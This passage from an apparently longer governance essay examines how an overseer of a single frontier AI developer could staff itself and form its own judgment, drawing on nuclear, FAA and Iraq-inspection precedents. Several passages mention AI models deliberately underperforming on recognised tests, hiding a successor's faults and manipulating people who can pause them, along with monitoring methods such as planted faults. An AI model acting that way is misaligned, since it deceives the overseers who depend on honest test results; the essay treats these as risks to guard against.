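This defence is stronger than most claims of commercial secrecy, because a leaked method could accelerate the race. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, because the same redactions protected its business. An outsider who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of it was dangerous to release and how much was only commercially valuable.

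Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had argued for the opposite priority six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She says developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and developers could learn from each other's methods. Publication would also help people tell good evaluators from lenient ones, because if an evaluator publishes only its verdict, a company can hire a lenient one and few people will notice.

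The November review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why the verdict alone is not enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra went further and thought, judging by METR's work and Anthropic's policy, that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by November.

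Anthropic wrote that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy. An aircraft maker also helps interpret the rules it must meet, but the FAA makes the final decision.

A government threshold could still miss an acceleration like Anthropic's. Progress there roughly doubled in speed, and METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations identifies models that need scrutiny, but an official who watched only that number would have seen no sign of the acceleration.

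## How the overseer of a single AI developer could form its own judgment

Today, an evaluator of AI developers can compare one company's claims with another's and recruit people who have worked at several. Neither would be possible for long if a single company or joint government project built all the frontier models.

### Who has proposed a single project

No government has set up a centralized project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task, but in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for one like the wartime Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could run a single project more safely, without taking a position on whether it should.

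Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. The board would vote before the project trained a large model, after the main stage of training, before anyone inside the project used the model, and before the model gained access to more systems. Each step would need a supermajority. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. Its members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. The energy department can reject that board's recommendations, but the AI project would have to obey its board.

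Hastings-Woodhouse also considers where the experts would come from if the project had already brought in most of the AI companies' staff. She suggests drawing on the government's AI centre, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, and people who test defence technology. She warns that a good publication record in machine learning does not qualify someone to judge these risks. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

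These sources could supply a first board and some of its staff. But METR and Redwood know how frontier developers work partly because several developers have given them access. After a merger, they would depend on a single project for new experience.

Other proposals are international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would ban everyone except one consortium from training models that need more than a set amount of computing. The consortium would screen candidates for expertise, conflicts of interest and security. Its researchers could go to prison for disclosing secrets, and non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. The paper says that an auditing body could complement the consortium, but does not design one. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium and suggests that it could develop evaluations, in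 which case the developer would write some of its own tests.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research group Forethought prefers a different model, the organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite network. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of the founding members would all be able to shut down the project's data centres. However, the treaty would not give governments their own specialists to advise them on when to stop the project.

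### What the overseer would lose and gain

If there were only one AI project, nearly every experienced recruit would have helped build the system under review, and the overseer's staff would have only one other employer in their field. Research on the revolving door suggests this would make leniency more tempting.

The overseer would also find test results harder to interpret. Suppose three companies test whether their models will help someone make a biological weapon, and one reports far fewer problems than the others. An evaluator can ask whether that company's model is safer or its test is weaker. With a single developer, the overseer could compare new results only with that developer's earlier ones.

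Some proposed measures would stop working if there were only one developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) estimates how much damage a model could do partly by comparing its autonomy with that of the most autonomous system in the sector. A sole developer's newest model would usually be that system, so it would get the top score whether or not it was dangerous.

Secrecy rules could cut the overseer off from its best witnesses. Under the consortium's rules, a former researcher who told the overseer about a failed experiment would risk prison unless the law made an exception. With that exception, the rules could help the overseer, because they would bar former researchers from similar work anywhere else and make the overseer the only place they could keep using what they knew.

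Specialists' pay might also fall once only one developer is left, because salaries and share awards partly reflect competition between developers. Suppose a developer pays its specialists £1 million a year while it has rivals and £400,000 once they are gone, and the overseer pays £150,000. A specialist who joined the overseer would then take a pay cut of £250,000 instead of £850,000, which is still large but which more people could afford.

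Pay might not fall. In Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models, and their employees might own shares that a monopoly would make more valuable. Banks, chip makers and foreign developers would still want some of the same people. But Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project. The overseer could try to recruit them, though it would have to ask them to accept similar security rules.

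The overseer might also have more time. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could stop at a danger threshold without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. But a foreign rival could still create that pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging the Western developers might lead China to speed up as well.

### A staffing example

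Suppose the developer employs 1,000 specialists, of whom 80 leave each year. The overseer wants 40 competent specialists. Each recruit needs a year of training and stays for four years in total, so only three of those years count. The overseer must therefore hire

40 ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 13 people a year

The overseer would employ about 53 people at any time, including trainees. If they all came from the developer, the overseer would have to recruit about one in six of the people who leave the developer.

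An overseer of this size would have four competent specialists for every 100 at the developer. By comparison, Naval Reactors had about five headquarters engineers for every 100 people at its two laboratories, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer than two engineers for every 100 people in Boeing's certification unit.

The result depends heavily on how long people stay and how many leave the developer:

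| Assumption changed | Leavers the overseer must hire each year | Share of all leavers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 1 in 6 |
| Recruits stay three years | 20 | 1 in 4 |
| Recruits stay six years | 8 | 1 in 10 |
| Only 40 people leave the developer each year | 13 | 1 in 3 |
| Half the competent staff come from elsewhere and need two years' training | 7, plus 10 outsiders | 1 in 12 |

Fewer people would probably leave after a merger, because they could no longer move to a rival. Some of those who still left would be retiring or unable to get a security clearance. If only 40 people left each year and half of them were unsuitable, the overseer would have to hire two of every three of the other 20. No employer could count on that, especially one that paid less.

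Training outsiders would relieve much of the pressure to hire from the developer. If half the competent staff came from universities and other industries, the overseer would employ about 67 people instead of 53, because outsiders would spend longer in training. At £200,000 each for pay and overheads, the extra 14 people would cost £2.8 million a year. The outsiders would also have no former colleagues at the developer.

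The example describes an overseer that has reached its full size. A new one would need 40 competent people at once, which is half the number who leave the developer in a year. The best time to recruit them would be before the companies merged, when the overseer could still hire from each company. Its first staff would then know several ways of building a frontier model, and could ask why the project had chosen a particular one.

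### Building judgment at each level

The overseer could use five methods to form its own judgment. The costs and delays below are rough guesses, meant to show which methods are cheap and which are slow. The costs assume £200,000 a year for each specialist and £2 an hour for each AI chip.

| Method | Level it mainly supports | Cost a year | Delay | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on open-weight or smaller models | Ask | £18 million for 1,000 chips | About a year | Frontier models may behave differently |
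| Standing outside panel | Ask | £1 million | A few months | Part-time members fall behind |
| Guaranteed access to records and staff | Check | £2 million for 10 resident specialists | A few months once the law is in force | The developer decides what to record |
| Own computing and research | Reproduce | £175 million for 10,000 chips | Two to three years | Too small to repeat frontier training |
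| Fixed terms with no return to the developer | All three | £4 million in leaving payments | None for new recruits | Puts off good candidates |

Recruits could learn what to ask by practising on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A trainee could train such a model to hide a skill during tests, then see which tests still reveal it. This would teach her how tests can fail, and she would need nothing from the developer to do it. But if the law stopped everyone but the developer from training large models, the best open-weight model would stop improving when the ban began. Each year, the models trainees had practised on would fall further behind the ones they had to judge.

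A standing panel of outside scientists could also ask useful questions, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did for early nuclear power. The £1 million would pay 15 members for 40 days a year, along with a small staff. The panel would be wise to include people from fields such as biosecurity and computer security, who could remain experts without working on the project. Professors of machine learning would gradually fall behind on the most advanced work unless the panel had full access to it.

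To check answers, the overseer's staff would need to work at the developer and have a legal right to see what they wanted. METR's employees at Anthropic lack that right. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have the same access to data centres, information and people that on-site contractors have.

Mehta's formula for counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave shows how much access matters:

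weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The access and independence weights each have a maximum of 1. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers who can see the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. These values are unmeasured placeholders. With them, 1,000 hours of work by fully independent testers who can only send questions would count as 200, or as 1,000 if they had full access. If the developer's own testers had full access but an independence weight of 0.3, their 1,000 hours would count as 300, more than those of the independent testers who could only send questions.

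Even with full access to records, the overseer can't learn what nobody wrote down, so it needs to hear from the developer's staff. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. She would also let any technical employee briefly halt a training run, with more senior approval required for a longer pause. In a project with no competitors, these employees might be the only people able to recognise a mistake early.

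To **reproduce** results, the overseer needs its own computers. It could rerun the developer's safety tests on the finished model fairly cheaply, but repeating the training would be far harder. If 10,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the size at which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission to train a model. Those chips would cost more than twice the British AI Security Institute's whole budget.

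The overseer could repeat the developer's experiments on a smaller scale. If the developer claimed that a new method stopped models from deceiving their users, the overseer could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. A failure would be a good reason to doubt the method, but a success would be weaker evidence for it, because some behaviour might appear only in larger models.

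Several governments could share the cost of this research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. One version would focus on understanding and controlling AI systems. Such a laboratory could serve as a technical support organisation for the overseer, as long as it stayed separate from the developer.

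Fixed terms with no return would protect judgment at every level, but specialists would have to leave the field after four years. The figures in the table assume that the overseer pays each person who leaves £150,000 a year for two years while they find other work. The overseer could also offer its best people permanent posts, or make the terms much longer, at the risk of relying on outdated knowledge.

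### Checking the developer with its own models

The overseer might need AI to keep up with the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if automated research made development 30 times faster, reviewing it could take 30 times as many hours or more. An overseer that had needed 40 specialists would need 1,200, more than the developer employs in the example. She proposes limiting how much the project could speed up and, with the board's approval, letting its risk monitoring team use the project's own models to forecast dangers.

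Those models would probably be the best tools available, since nobody else could build better ones. But a model might miss faults in a newer model because the same company trained both on much the same data. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, and a model that can do that might also be able to hide a successor's faults.

The developer would also control the overseer's tools. It could withdraw a model, change it without notice, or read the overseer's questions to learn what the overseer suspected. The overseer could prevent much of this by keeping a fixed copy of the model on computers that the developer couldn't reach, although a second copy would give thieves another target. The overseer could also give the same work to an open-weight model. That model would be weaker and miss more, but a fault that only it reported would be worth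 investigating.

A method from software testing could help the overseer measure what a tool misses. Suppose its staff secretly add 20 faults to a set of safety records and ask the developer's model to review them. The model finds 15 of the planted faults and 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the model has found three-quarters of them, so there are about

30 ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 40 real faults

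and about 10 are still hidden. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to find, or if the model recognises them as a test and tries harder. People would have to design the faults carefully and check a sample of the records themselves.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also bar the person with the authority to carry out an emergency pause from interacting with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The overseer could apply the same rule to whoever makes its final decisions. They would then rely on colleagues who had used the model, but would not have spent weeks working with it themselves.

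### What happened to the weapons inspectors in Iraq

An international overseer would have to decide whether to borrow specialists from its member governments or employ them itself. The United Nations tried both in Iraq.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. According to the United Nations (2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and continued to pay. This was practical because governments already employed many of the experts on such weapons.

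But those inspectors still had employers at home. Critics alleged that UNSCOM was not impartial and that Western intelligence agencies had used it to spy on Iraq. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the official British inquiry into the Iraq war, says the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected these allegations. By then UNSCOM had withdrawn from Iraq, before the American and British bombing of December 1998, and Iraq had refused to let it return, as the Washington Institute recounts.

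In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN recruited and paid the new inspectors, and the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return. In October 2002 a British minister told MPs that he knew of seven British people working there full-time, but that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government whom it hired (UK Parliament (2002)).

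The money for the inspections came from Iraq's own oil exports, through a programme that the UN ran, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. Iraq therefore could not stop the payments. A levy on an AI developer could fund its overseer in the same way.

The inspectorate lost much of its experience in the change. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for jobs at UNMOVIC. The new commission planned to train a roster of outside experts and call them in on UN contracts when an inspection needed a particular skill. It scheduled its first training course for July 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections*. Iraq did not admit the inspectors until November 2002, so UNMOVIC had more than two years to prepare. An AI overseer that changed its staffing while the developer kept working would not have that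 time.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, argued for creating a permanent inspection body before inspectors' expertise was lost again. It warned that inspectors lent by states for each new crisis would have uneven training and no experience of working together, and that people would suspect them of bias.

UNMOVIC's contracts would suit an international AI overseer, because staff who worked only for the overseer could not take orders from a government. This would be especially useful if one country had most of the votes and hosted half the data centres, as the United States would in Forethought's plan. But independence from governments would solve only part of the overseer's problem. UNMOVIC could hire chemists and missile engineers who had never worked for Iraq, while the overseer of the world's only frontier developer would find few experts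 who had not worked for that developer.

### Could any staffing plan be enough?

Sceptics doubt that expertise would matter much once a single project became powerful. Forethought points out that competitors limit each other whether or not anyone in government wants them to, whereas leaders can reverse a policy of checking a single project. With no rivals, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might be able to decide whether to share power, in which case an overseer could reach the right conclusion and be unable to act on it.

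The best response is to give other people physical control over things the project needs. In Forethought's 2026 plan, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Governments would find this harder to reverse than a promise to obey a board. The members would still need specialists to tell them when to refuse, and the controls would have to be in place before the project became powerful enough to reject them.

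A different objection is that the specialists may have nothing to judge. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Hiring 40 good people would not change that. She concludes that the project should have to prove its models safe and should stop when it can't, even if that delays AGI. A government that had built the project to beat China might not accept the delay. The Atomic Energy Commission had much less at stake when it approved the Fermi reactor despite its own experts' doubts.

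Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central government regulator is poorly suited to AI. He proposes that governments authorise several private overseers, which would compete while meeting certain standards, and that developers choose whether to join. If there were only one developer, all the overseers would compete for the same customer, and the most lenient might win. The government could instead appoint two overseers and give both full access. Each could then catch the other's mistakes, but if each wanted 40 specialists under the assumptions of the staffing example, together they would have to hire a third of the people who leave the developer.

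The overseer might find it easier to form its own judgment if there were more than one group of developers. Forethought tentatively thinks that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Hausenloy and colleagues, who support the consortium, say it could instead consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They say different approaches might speed up safety research, though this arrangement would make security and control harder. Having several laboratories would also let the overseer ask one to check another's work, as Naval Reactors does, and hire from both.
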